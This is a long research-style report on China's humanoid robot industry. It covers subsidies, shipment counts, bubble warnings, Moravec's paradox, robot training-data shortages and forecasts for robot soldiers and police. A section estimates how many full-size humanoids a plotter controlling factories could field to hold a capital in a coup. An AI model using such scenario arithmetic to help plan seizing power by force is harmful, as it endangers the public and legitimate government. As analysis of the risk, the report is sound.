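China's industry ministry said in its *Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023) that it wanted Chinese companies to mass-produce humanoids of an advanced international standard by 2025 and to have a secure supply chain by 2027. It also listed guarding important sites among the special uses it hoped for, which would require robots to walk reliably over difficult ground, understand their surroundings and make decisions. The ministry set no date or number for robot guards, so the document is evidence of official interest in them but not of a programme to deploy them.

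*Embodied AI*, from the German think tank MERICS, reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 lists embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body, as a top "new industry track". A national venture capital fund and three regional funds are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other emerging technologies. That averages 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) a year, but nobody has said how much will go to humanoids. *Does China have a robot bubble?* (The Star, 2025) reports that the city of Beijing started a $14 billion fund for AI and robotics in general, while Shanghai put about $77 million into one for embodied AI alone.

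Cities compete to attract robot companies. The Dongguan Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025-2027 年）* (2025) sets 2027 targets of at least 1,000 companies and 100 billion yuan in revenue for the city's robot industry. Seven city agencies in Chongqing issued support measures for embodied-AI robots in December 2024. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects, according to MERICS, and others subsidise purchases. Beijing's Yizhuang district offers free workspace, computing support and vouchers for training data, according to a Reuters investigation carried by SigmaLive, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*. A robot factory there went from planning to production in four months.

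The state is also a major customer. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed tenders and found that Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million the year before that. State Grid, the national power utility, plans to spend another $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs.

In June 2026 the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies told ten provinces to find at least 20 sites each where humanoids could train on real work. The programme's planning template gives the example of ten robots that plug high-voltage test cables into battery packs. Each robot has 15 seconds to insert or remove a plug and must succeed at least 99% of the time. A robot that worked at that pace and only just met the standard would fail about once every 25 minutes.

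### Centres for recording data

Dozens of state-backed centres now employ people to teach robots by teleoperation. UBTech runs one in Liuzhou, Guangxi, with more than 100 humanoids, which it supplied along with related hardware under an $18 million government contract. Trainers wearing headsets guide the robots as they sort crates, package noodles and make coffee. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer about 50. Three staff members told Reuters that the centre had no clear path to profit.

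Another centre, in Yizhuang, has more than 120 humanoids practising tasks such as changing nappies and scooping popcorn, according to *China’s humanoid robots have captivated the world* (Liu and He, 2026). The centre's operator, X-Humanoid, sells the resulting data to robot makers for up to $150 an hour.

The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, told Reuters that the sector has about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data and needs 100 million. At $150 an hour, the missing data would cost about

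99.5 million × 150 ≈ $15 billion.

China could afford that, but the target of 100 million hours is little more than a guess. There may also be cheaper methods. Generalist collected its half a million hours without robots.

### How many robots

Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in 2025 differ by thousands. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Morgan Stanley's range is in The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, the state news agency Xinhua's figure is in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Bank of America's total is in a Bank of America Institute paper.

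| Source of the 2025 estimate | Humanoids worldwide | Chinese share | Humanoids from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 13,000–16,000 | About 90% | 1,300–1,600 |
| MERICS | About 14,200, calculated from 12,800 made in China | About 90% | About 1,400 |
| Xinhua | About 18,000, calculated from 14,400 Chinese shipments | About 80% | About 3,600 |
| Bank of America | 20,000 | About 95% | About 1,000 |

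Bank of America's estimate that Chinese makers shipped 95% of humanoids therefore means about 19,000 Chinese robots and 1,000 others. The second number is plausible, because Omdia found that Figure, Agility and Tesla shipped 150–500 each, or 450–1,500 together, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Bank of America and Omdia roughly agree about the American makers, so most of the gap between their totals must come from Chinese robots. They may differ on whether to count robots with wheels, very small models, or machines that a maker sends to its own data centre.

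The 95% figure reflects where the makers are based, not where the robots work or what they can do. It counts a small dancing robot the same as a full-size factory model.

Counts for the first half of 2026 are closer together. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, over 97% of them from Chinese makers, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to over 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The table uses Counterpoint's figures for 2026, and the third-quarter numbers are calculated from each maker's share.

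| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT | 5,168 (Omdia) | About 9,700 | About 4,600 |
| Unitree | 5,500 (Sputnik) | Over 7,000 | About 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,079, full-size only | Not given | About 3,200 |
| Booster Robotics | Not given | Not given | About 850 |
| Galbot | Not given | Not given | About 800 |

Omdia ranked AGIBOT first in 2025, while *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts Unitree first. The two companies' numbers are so close that a small difference in definition could reverse their order.

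An industry ministry official said in July that China expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 62,000 in the last quarter to reach that number, nearly four times as many as in the third. A total of about 54,000 looks more likely, well below Bank of America's forecast of 90,000.

### Sizes, prices and buyers

Most of these robots are small. Morgan Stanley expects half-size models to make up about 70% of shipments in 2026, according to The Business Times' *How many will survive?* (2026). The best known is Unitree's G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, weighs about 35 kg and costs around €11,650. Full-size robots cost much more. Leju's Kuavo sold for an average of about $46,000 in 2025, down 26% in a year. UBTech earned $122 million from humanoids that year and shipped 1,079 full-size ones, which works out to about $113,000 per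 robot, though some of that revenue probably came from software and services.

MERICS cites a Chinese securities firm's estimate that a factory humanoid would have to cost no more than 160,000 yuan (about $22,000) to pay for itself. That is two years of a worker's pay at 80,000 yuan a year, so the estimate assumes the robot does a whole worker's job. If the robot did half the job, the limit would be 80,000 yuan.

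Entertainment was the largest use in 2025. The World of Chinese (2026) cites a report in *Yi Magazine* that most of the more than 10,000 humanoids sold by Unitree and AGIBOT went to cultural and entertainment performances. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but "commercial" presumably includes robots that greet customers, so the figure doesn't necessarily show a rapid move into factories. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and says factories and warehouses are still testing whether humanoids are useful. One theme park chain expects to have about 1,000 AGIBOT robots by the end of the year.

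Laboratories, schools and robot competitions are steady customers of Unitree and Booster. Pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities use Galbot's wheeled humanoid to pick medicines from shelves. Galbot says the robot takes about a minute per item and succeeds over 95% of the time. Police forces and the army are still minor customers, as far as public records show.

Rental firms have also bought many robots. Chinese state media count more than 153,000 robot rental businesses. That is nearly three times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide since the start of 2025, so most of these businesses can't own a humanoid. Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou, paid $30,000 for his first humanoid and charges about $443 a day, so he would recover the price after 68 days of rental. Ai told Liu and He that today's humanoids are "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own.

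### Warnings of a bubble

In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's state planning commission, said the humanoid sector faced "the challenge of balancing the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", as Fortune (2025) reports. The commission had counted more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that too many similar models could leave less room for research.

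Official concern grew after Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in August 2026 and then lost over half their peak value. Mediafax's *China pune frână „nebuniei” roboților umanoizi* (2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators had privately told investment firms to expect stricter approval of new share listings. On 9 October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published guidelines that discourage blind investment and bubbles but also promote wider use of humanoids, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026).

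Some sales may not reflect real demand. VietTimes' *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi “thổi phồng” doanh thu* (2026) cites Chinese press reports that local governments and robot companies often set up data centres together, with the government contributing 80–90% of the money. The centre then buys its robots from the company that helped found it. In 30 humanoid tenders that the news site The Paper examined, state-owned firms paid 74% of the total value.

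There seems to be no public count of idle or resold humanoids, so falling rents are the best available sign that supply has outgrown demand. The rental platform Sharebot told Reuters that a dancing robot now costs $440–600 a day, down from about $1,500 last year. Planned capacity also looks excessive. The new factory in Yizhuang is meant to make 500,000 robots a year by 2030. Smart Analytics Global expects that many humanoids to be shipped worldwide that year, though the factory's total may include other kinds of robots.

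Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that waste is part of the Chinese method, because it lets the government discover which companies can survive. If she is right, many makers could go bankrupt without much damage to China's ability to build robots, because the factories, parts suppliers and engineers would still be available to the government.

### Makers outside China

American companies shipped far fewer humanoids in 2025 than they had planned or announced the capacity to make. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla's internal plan was to make roughly 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. Figure announced a factory in March 2025 that could make up to 12,000 robots a year, and in 2023 Agility had announced one that could make more than 10,000 a year. By Omdia's count, none of the three shipped more than 500 in 2025. Tesla clearly missed its target, but Figure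 and Agility didn't necessarily miss one, because they had announced only the most their factories could make.

Optimus was not yet on public sale in August 2026. Musk has said it should eventually cost about $20,000, but Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an earlier version cost $50,000–60,000 in small quantities. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

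The Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026. The ban protects American makers from cheaper rivals but, for now, leaves the United States with very few humanoids. China depends on foreign companies too. MERICS says most leading Chinese makers use computing products from the American company NVIDIA, and that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement. Foreign governments could therefore delay a Chinese robot force by restricting exports, at least until Chinese suppliers caught up.

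### What volume can teach a robot

Mass production should make robots cheaper. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Bank of America expects yearly shipments to reach 1.2 million by 2030 and the parts for a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000. If shipments grow steadily from its 2026 forecast, the total ever made will double about seven times, so each doubling would multiply the cost by

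(17,000 / 35,000)^(1/7) ≈ 0.90.

A 10% saving per doubling is modest compared with about 20% for solar panels, so the price forecast is reasonable if the sales forecast is reasonable too.

Production also exposes faults, because a pharmacy robot that works day and night will run into problems that laboratory tests miss. Galbot already knows that most of its robot's failures come from difficulty grasping items. Hands will probably need the most work. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told Liu and He that robot hands overheat, break easily when knocked and wear out quickly, and that engineers have no existing solution to copy.

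The value of the data depends on what the robots do. If 50,000 humanoids each recorded 2,000 hours of work a year, they would produce the 100 million hours that Zhao mentioned in one year. But a robot that performs the same dance every day adds almost no useful data after the first week, and one that greets tourists provides little data on using its hands.

There is some evidence of progress in factory work. UBTech told Liu and He that its best models reach about 80% of human productivity at stacking boxes and sorting packages, a level it had earlier hoped to reach by 2027. But a staff member at the company's centre in Liuzhou told Reuters that the robots there did simple tasks at only 20% of a person's speed or output, and thought they might catch up in two to three years.

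### Enough robots for a police force

Suppose companies ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026, nearly all of them Chinese, and 30% are full-size:

54,000 × 0.3 ≈ 16,000 robots.

By the earlier estimate of 1.9 robots per round-the-clock post, which assumes 80% availability, a year's output of full-size robots could staff about 8,400 posts. The same posts would take about 35,000 human officers. Even if every robot could do everything an officer does, they would replace less than 2% of China's roughly two million police.

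The assumption about ability is far too generous, since many full-size humanoids stand at reception desks. A stricter count might include only UBTech's Walker S series, which the company designed for factory work. UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of these robots in 2026, enough to replace about 11,000 officers under the same assumptions.

A plotter who wants only to hold the capital needs far fewer robots. About 4,500 could cover the posts of 10,000 officers who normally work in shifts, but matching all 10,000 on the streets at once during a crisis would take about 19,000. China's 2026 output of full-size humanoids falls between those two numbers, so a plotter who controlled the factories could have enough machines for a coup within about a year, although none of them could yet make an arrest.

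If Bank of America's forecast for 2030 is right and the share of full-size robots stays the same, manufacturers would make about 360,000 full-size robots that year, enough to cover the posts of nearly 800,000 officers. Three years at that rate would produce more than the whole Chinese police would need. The forecast may well be too high, as it appears to be for 2026, but a delay of a few years would matter little if robots still couldn't restrain people by then.

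## What Moravec's paradox predicts

Moravec's paradox is the most common reason for expecting robots' abilities to lag behind both the capacity to manufacture them and the AI systems that would command them. If it is right, software will be able to plan a crackdown long before a robot can handcuff anyone. The paradox is a fair guide to which enforcement tasks are hardest, though it seems to have been wrong about walking. It does not predict when robots will be able to do any of these tasks.

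### Moravec's claim

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that in the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

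Moravec explained the difference by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors needed to see and move to survive, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly without noticing because, until recently, they had no machines to compare themselves with. They also overlook how impressive seeing and walking are, because everybody can do them.

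Moravec thought that robots would catch up once computers were fast enough, and he used the eye to estimate how fast that was. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million places in the image, ten times a second. If a computer needs at least a hundred instructions for each detection, matching the retina takes about

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion operations per second.

Scaling this up to all the neurons in the brain gave him 10 trillion. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls predicting in the 1980s that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

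The computing power arrived early, but robots did not become as capable as people. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do about 11 trillion simple operations a second. In 1991 Moravec expected that by about 2010, robots with a billion operations a second would climb stairs safely, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and investigate bomb threats. Any modern phone is faster than that. Fast computers were not enough, though they were evidently necessary, since today's walking and grasping software could not run without them.

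### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, tried to explain what else was missing in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (2024). He starts by estimating how much computing a human brain does. It has about 100 trillion connections, each of which carries between 1 and 100 signals a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds before the age of 30, so learning everything a 30-year-old knows takes at most

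10⁹ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

According to Erdil, the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least that much computing power and far more data than a person takes in. If they learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be superhuman. So the brain must have better ways of learning, at least for the skills at which people still outperform AI.

He then asks what evolution could have contributed. At one byte per connection, a brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which hold 750 megabytes at two bits each (Erdil's figure is about 400). The connections therefore hold more than 130,000 times as much information as the genome. Genes can't store what a person knows, but they can store a general design for the brain, a method of learning and some basic instincts, which evolution improved.

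Evolution would have most improved skills that were both old and valuable to survival, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old too, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the animals around it are bad at it, so evolution would have improved it less. This explains why computers can exchange information so easily, which Moravec's argument from age alone does not.

The argument is less convincing for walking than for knowledge. A foal can walk within a couple of hours of birth, without years of practice. A short set of genetic instructions is evidently enough to build most of that skill, which suggests that engineers might find a fairly compact controller too.

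Erdil also suggests that a large gap between the best and the typical person at a task, after equal training, is a sign that AI will do the task relatively soon. Evolution has pushed everybody close to the same high standard at old, valuable skills, so the gap in those is small. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as the average, for example, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. Erdil expected early progress in mathematics, software engineering, writing, composing and parts of senior management, and much later progress in the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

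The rule can mislead when a skill depends partly on muscle. A fit adult might run 100 metres in 14 seconds, less than 50% slower than the human record. This small gap suggests that sprinting would be hard for machines, but motors can be stronger than legs, and a humanoid beat the record in August 2026. Arrests pose a similar problem, because a large officer has an advantage over a small one that has nothing to do with learning. Erdil treats variation as one signal among many.

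### An untested rule

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A fair test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. Instead, AI researchers mostly notice tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because these are good tests of progress, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because these make money. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

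Researchers can create a false paradox by ignoring tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with 250 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, and so are half the tasks that are hard for people, so there is no relationship between what people find hard and what is hard for machines. If researchers ignore the 500 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

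Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that machines can master without common sense. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in closed domains, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics and programming, which counts against the strongest form of Narayanan's view. But computers can check many answers in both fields, and Narayanan had suggested that a lack of such checks may be what limits AI reasoning elsewhere.

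Narayanan's most important example for enforcement is computer vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until it suddenly improved. In the ImageNet competition, software had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The best entry was wrong about 26% of the time in 2011, 15% in 2012 and under 4% in 2015. Most of the ideas behind this improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers had lacked fast graphics processors to run them on. Narayanan concludes that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, where a similar breakthrough could happen at any time.

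His point about selection applies less to a comparison of enforcement tasks, because nobody chose those tasks for their interest to AI researchers. But arresting someone who resists is hard for people as well as machines. Officers train for it and often need a colleague's help, so the popular slogan that what is easy for people is hard for machines doesn't fit this task. Even so, in machines, skills that depend on touch, balance and reading people can lag far behind planning and calculation.

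Evolutionary age is a poor guide to which physical skills robots lag in most. Animals with backbones have walked on land for over 300 million years, while the oldest known stone tools are about 3 million years old. If older skills were harder to automate, walking should be harder for machines than using tools. But learned controllers now take robots up and down ordinary stairs, and robot hands are still clumsy. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg names drones and quadrupeds as the two great successes of robotics in the past decade, although flying and walking on four legs are both far older than folding a shirt.

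A shortage of data explains the pattern better than the reason Goldberg gives there, which is that hands can move in too many ways. A hand has about 20 degrees of freedom, whereas language is a single string of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000. If each joint had ten positions, a hand could take 10²⁰ postures, but there are even more five-word strings (20,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²¹), so the number of possibilities can't be the whole reason.

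### The 100,000-year gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for their own purposes, but robots have no comparable supply of existing data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that a record linking what a robot saw to how it moved, what it touched and how it failed does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

Goldberg put a number on the difference in a journal editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported held about one year. The text alone is enough to reach his figure. *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025) gives tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the training data of leading models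 in 2024. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. For 20 trillion tokens, that gives

20 trillion / 1.3 / 300 ≈ 51 billion minutes ≈ 98,000 years

of reading day and night.

The table compares 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours, with the sizes of five training datasets. The first size comes from IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the next two from *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the last two from Generalist.

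| Training data | Recorded with | Hours | Years | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots | 2,000 | 0.2 | 440,000 times |
| π0 | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 times |
| LingBot-VLA | Robots | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 times |
| GEN-0 | Portable devices and robots | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 times |
| GEN-1 | Devices worn by people | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 times |

Robots are clearly short of data, but nobody knows by how much, and estimates of the gap depend heavily on the unit. An hour of video takes far more tokens to store than an hour of reading. If a robot records ten pictures a second and each one counts as 250 tokens, π0's 10,000 hours come to 90 billion tokens, and the gap to 20 trillion is only about 220 times. However, most of those pictures are almost the same as the one before, so the token count overstates how much new information they contain. Sergey Levine,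 a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, estimated that the gap between his company's data and the datasets for models that handle both images and text was even smaller, at 10 to 100 times, in a podcast quoted in Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*.

A shortage of data can't be the only problem either. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the length of GEN-1's recordings, and can learn to make arrests in a few months at a police academy. This supports Erdil's view that the brain has a better way of learning. Touch probably matters too, as Brooks argues. If researchers found better learning methods or sensors, robots might need only a small fraction of the missing data.

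### Simulation, video and fleets

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more data, and it already works for walking and flying. Goldberg thinks it is unreliable for handling objects, because small errors in simulated friction or shape can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. In the interview, he describes pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon turns aside, in a direction that depends on contacts underneath it that are too small to see. People don't predict the movement exactly either, but they curl their fingers around the pencil and correct as they go. A robot that learned to do the same could perhaps succeed even with an imperfect simulator.

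Video offers much more variety. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, over a third of his gap. But it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat pictures, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that human data lacks commands that a robot can carry out directly. Ordinary web data doesn't teach a robot how hard to squeeze a bottle, but it does help the robot recognise unfamiliar objects. The same survey reports that when researchers removed web data from the training of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, performance hardly changed on familiar household tasks but fell on unfamiliar kinds of object.

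People can also record themselves on purpose. *world models for robotics* describes humans as robots already deployed at scale, with 8 billion of them each awake for 16 hours a day. A government could pay or order a million people to wear cameras for eight hours a day, and they would record 877 million hours in about 110 days.

The third reply is to run more robots. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton assumes that a robot gathers ten useful tokens a second and needs 2 trillion, which would take about 6,300 years. He raises this to 70,000 because the robot would often be idle or learn nothing new. Then he supposes a fleet of 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten of human video for each year of robot data:

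70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

Dividing by ten twice assumes that the gains from simulation and video multiply. If they add instead, each robot-year yields 21 years of data, and the project takes about 3.3 years. Raising the target to 20 trillion tokens extends the project to 33 years, or 3.3 with 10,000 robots. Paxton expected the smaller version to cost about a billion dollars. Makers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so the supply of robots is no longer the main obstacle. Paxton says it is harder to give them enough different things to do.

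Commercial robots can collect some of this data while doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. Each improvement makes the robots more useful, so the company can sell more of them and gather more data. But that data covers only package handling, and collecting data on arrests in the same way would require someone to deploy robots that could not yet arrest people well.

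Generalist argues that the shortage is already over. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) declares that robotics is "no longer limited by data" and reports that the model's prediction error falls according to the rule

error = (C / D)^α,

where D is the amount of training data and C and α are constants for each task. This means that more data reliably helps, but by less and less. If α were 0.1, a thousand times as much data would only halve the error. The Robot Report relays the company's later admission that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use. Its successor, GEN-1, did much better on several factory tasks with more data and improved methods, so the trend is real even if the slogan was premature.

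Roboticists disagree about whether training data alone will ever be enough to make robots reliable. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a public debate in May 2025, where MIT's Russ Tedrake talked about a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the training data grew, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. His colleague Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without an underlying model may work "until they suddenly don't". Her worry applies strongly to arrests, because the person being arrested is trying to create a situation the robot has never met.

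### The eight tasks

The two explanations often give different predictions for an enforcer's work.

| Task | If old, valuable skills are hardest | If skills with little data are hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Standing guard | Standing and noticing trouble are both hard | Easy: robots can practise balance in simulation, and camera footage is plentiful |
| Patrolling | Hard, because it depends on walking | Walking is easy; pushing through a crowd is harder |
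| Checking identity | Face recognition and pat-downs are hard; searching a database is easy | Faces are easy; pat-downs are hard |
| Searching a building | Hard throughout | Stairs are easy, cupboards are getting easier, hidden objects are hard |
| Dispersing a crowd | Hard at arm's length, easier from a distance | Hard wherever people push back |
| Arresting someone who resists | Very hard | Very hard |
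| Guarding detainees | Hard whenever a guard has to touch a prisoner | Routine is easy; fights are rare and therefore hard |
| Using lethal force | Aiming is easy; judging a threat is hard | Aiming is easy; recognising surrender is hard |

The predictions differ most clearly on walking and face recognition, and the explanation based on data fits both cases better. Robots learned to walk once they could practise in simulation, and software learned to recognise faces once it had millions of photographs to train on.

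Both explanations make arrest very hard. A struggle uses balance, grip and the ability to anticipate another body, all of which evolution had good reason to improve. It also leaves little usable data. American police make roughly seven million arrests a year. If 3% of them involve a two-minute struggle, that is

7,000,000 × 0.03 × 2 / 60 = 7,000 hours

of fighting a year, not far short of π0's entire robot dataset. Body cameras record much of it, though not how hard anybody pulls. A police force that collected this footage could probably teach a robot to recognise what a suspect is about to do. It would be much less use for teaching the robot to hold on.

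The paradox applies much less to watching. Watching doesn't require hands, and the sudden progress in computer vision after 2012 removed most of the difficulty, though crowded scenes still cause errors. The paradox also applies little to shooting, since aiming from a stationary robot is mostly geometry.

Moravec lists knowing by instinct "if the animal facing us is a threat" among the abilities that people evolved. A robot that has to spare bystanders and accept surrenders needs a similar ability to decide whether to shoot. The paradox therefore gives some reason to doubt that robots will soon be able to use force lawfully, but almost none to doubt that they can kill indiscriminately. A remote operator can supply the missing judgement over a video link, which helps with watching and shooting but not with searching people, because the operator can't feel what is in a coat pocket.

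### An order without dates

Even a perfect ranking of tasks by difficulty would not show when robots will be able to do them. If aiming is easier than arresting someone, robots could gain the two abilities one year apart or fifty. Predicting dates also requires a measure of how far robots still have to go and how fast they are improving, and each attempt to find one has had problems. Moravec used computing power, but computers reached the level he thought necessary before robots could do what he predicted.

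The pace of data collection is no better as a basis for a forecast, because robots might need much less than 877 million hours of data, or might still be clumsy when they had that much. When Generalist announced GEN-0, it was collecting over 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 877 million hours would take about 1,700 years. If the company doubled its rate every year, it would take about 11 years.

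Governments also don't necessarily deploy robots in order of task difficulty. Narayanan stresses that even successful inventions take years to spread, citing Waymo, which began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Part of that delay came from the need to avoid killing anyone, so a regime that tolerated accidents could deploy robots faster.

Progress on the hard tasks may also come all at once. Searching clothes, making arrests and moving prisoners all depend on a sense of touch and a controlled grip. If either improved as abruptly as vision did after 2012, robots could get better at all three within a few years.

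## Forecasts of when robots could replace enforcers

Published forecasts for robot soldiers and workers range from about a year to several decades. The forecasters disagree less than these dates suggest, because some are predicting when a robot will carry supplies and others when a robot will be able to do any manual job. None of the forecasts below gives a date for replacing police officers or guards.

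### What the forecasters predict

The earliest date comes from Foundation, which makes the Phantom humanoid. In 2026 its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the company aimed to field its technology with the US military, and if necessary in front-line conflict zones, within 12 to 18 months, according to Militarnyi, which means 2027 or early 2028. Foundation could meet this target with a few robots that carry boxes and do none of an enforcer's work. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* says Pathak also expects to start testing weapons on the robots as early as 2027. Foundation leases Phantoms for $100,000 a year each, so he has a reason to give investors and customers early dates.

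Pathak has also proposed the Phantom for the US southern border. In *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), he describes robots that would patrol rough ground and alert federal agents to possible crossings. The agents would presumably still make the arrests. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no pilot or contract with the company.

Chinese military researchers who modelled a building assault thought in August 2025 that the equipment could be available in five to ten years, or 2030–2035. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Reuters in September 2026 that humanoids were not practical battlefield systems but "could very well be" in five to ten years, or 2031–2036. The researchers work for a military university that could gain funding from such projects. Davis's institute receives money from Australia's defence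 department, but he does not sell robots. The similarity of the two forecasts is weak evidence for either, because people who are unsure often answer "five to ten years".

Brooks wrote in 2025 that it was "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs as well and more cheaply "any time within decades". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) makes a narrower formal prediction that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly. A gripper far clumsier than a hand might still be able to close a handcuff, so Brooks could be right about dexterity even if robots made some arrests by 2036. His warehouse-robot company competes with humanoid makers for money, and investors have asked him why it uses wheels.

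Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores predictions for accuracy, have less reason to exaggerate. In July 2026, 112 of them gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The figure had been 45% in October 2025. A robot could meet the price and learning criteria and still be too weak or unreliable for police work.

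In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected people to buy 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. Brooks doubts that even an expensive robot will be able to get around almost any American home by 2030. The two views are compatible if many of those household robots rely on remote operators.

Expert surveys about AI in general can mislead readers about when robots could replace enforcers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so AI could meet it before any robot could make an arrest.

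### Promises and deliveries

Companies have a poor record of predicting their own progress. Morris (2024) reports the table's first two promises by Elon Musk about Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports his latest. Antena 3's *În doi ani, 50.000 de roboți ar putea înlocui o parte dintre* gives Foundation's production plan, and Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* gives the number of robots Foundation has deployed.

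| Date of promise | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Optimus at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, with deliveries to other companies from 2025 | Musk postponed both within three months |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for others in 2026 | At most 500 shipped in 2025; not on public sale in August 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | At most 500 shipped |
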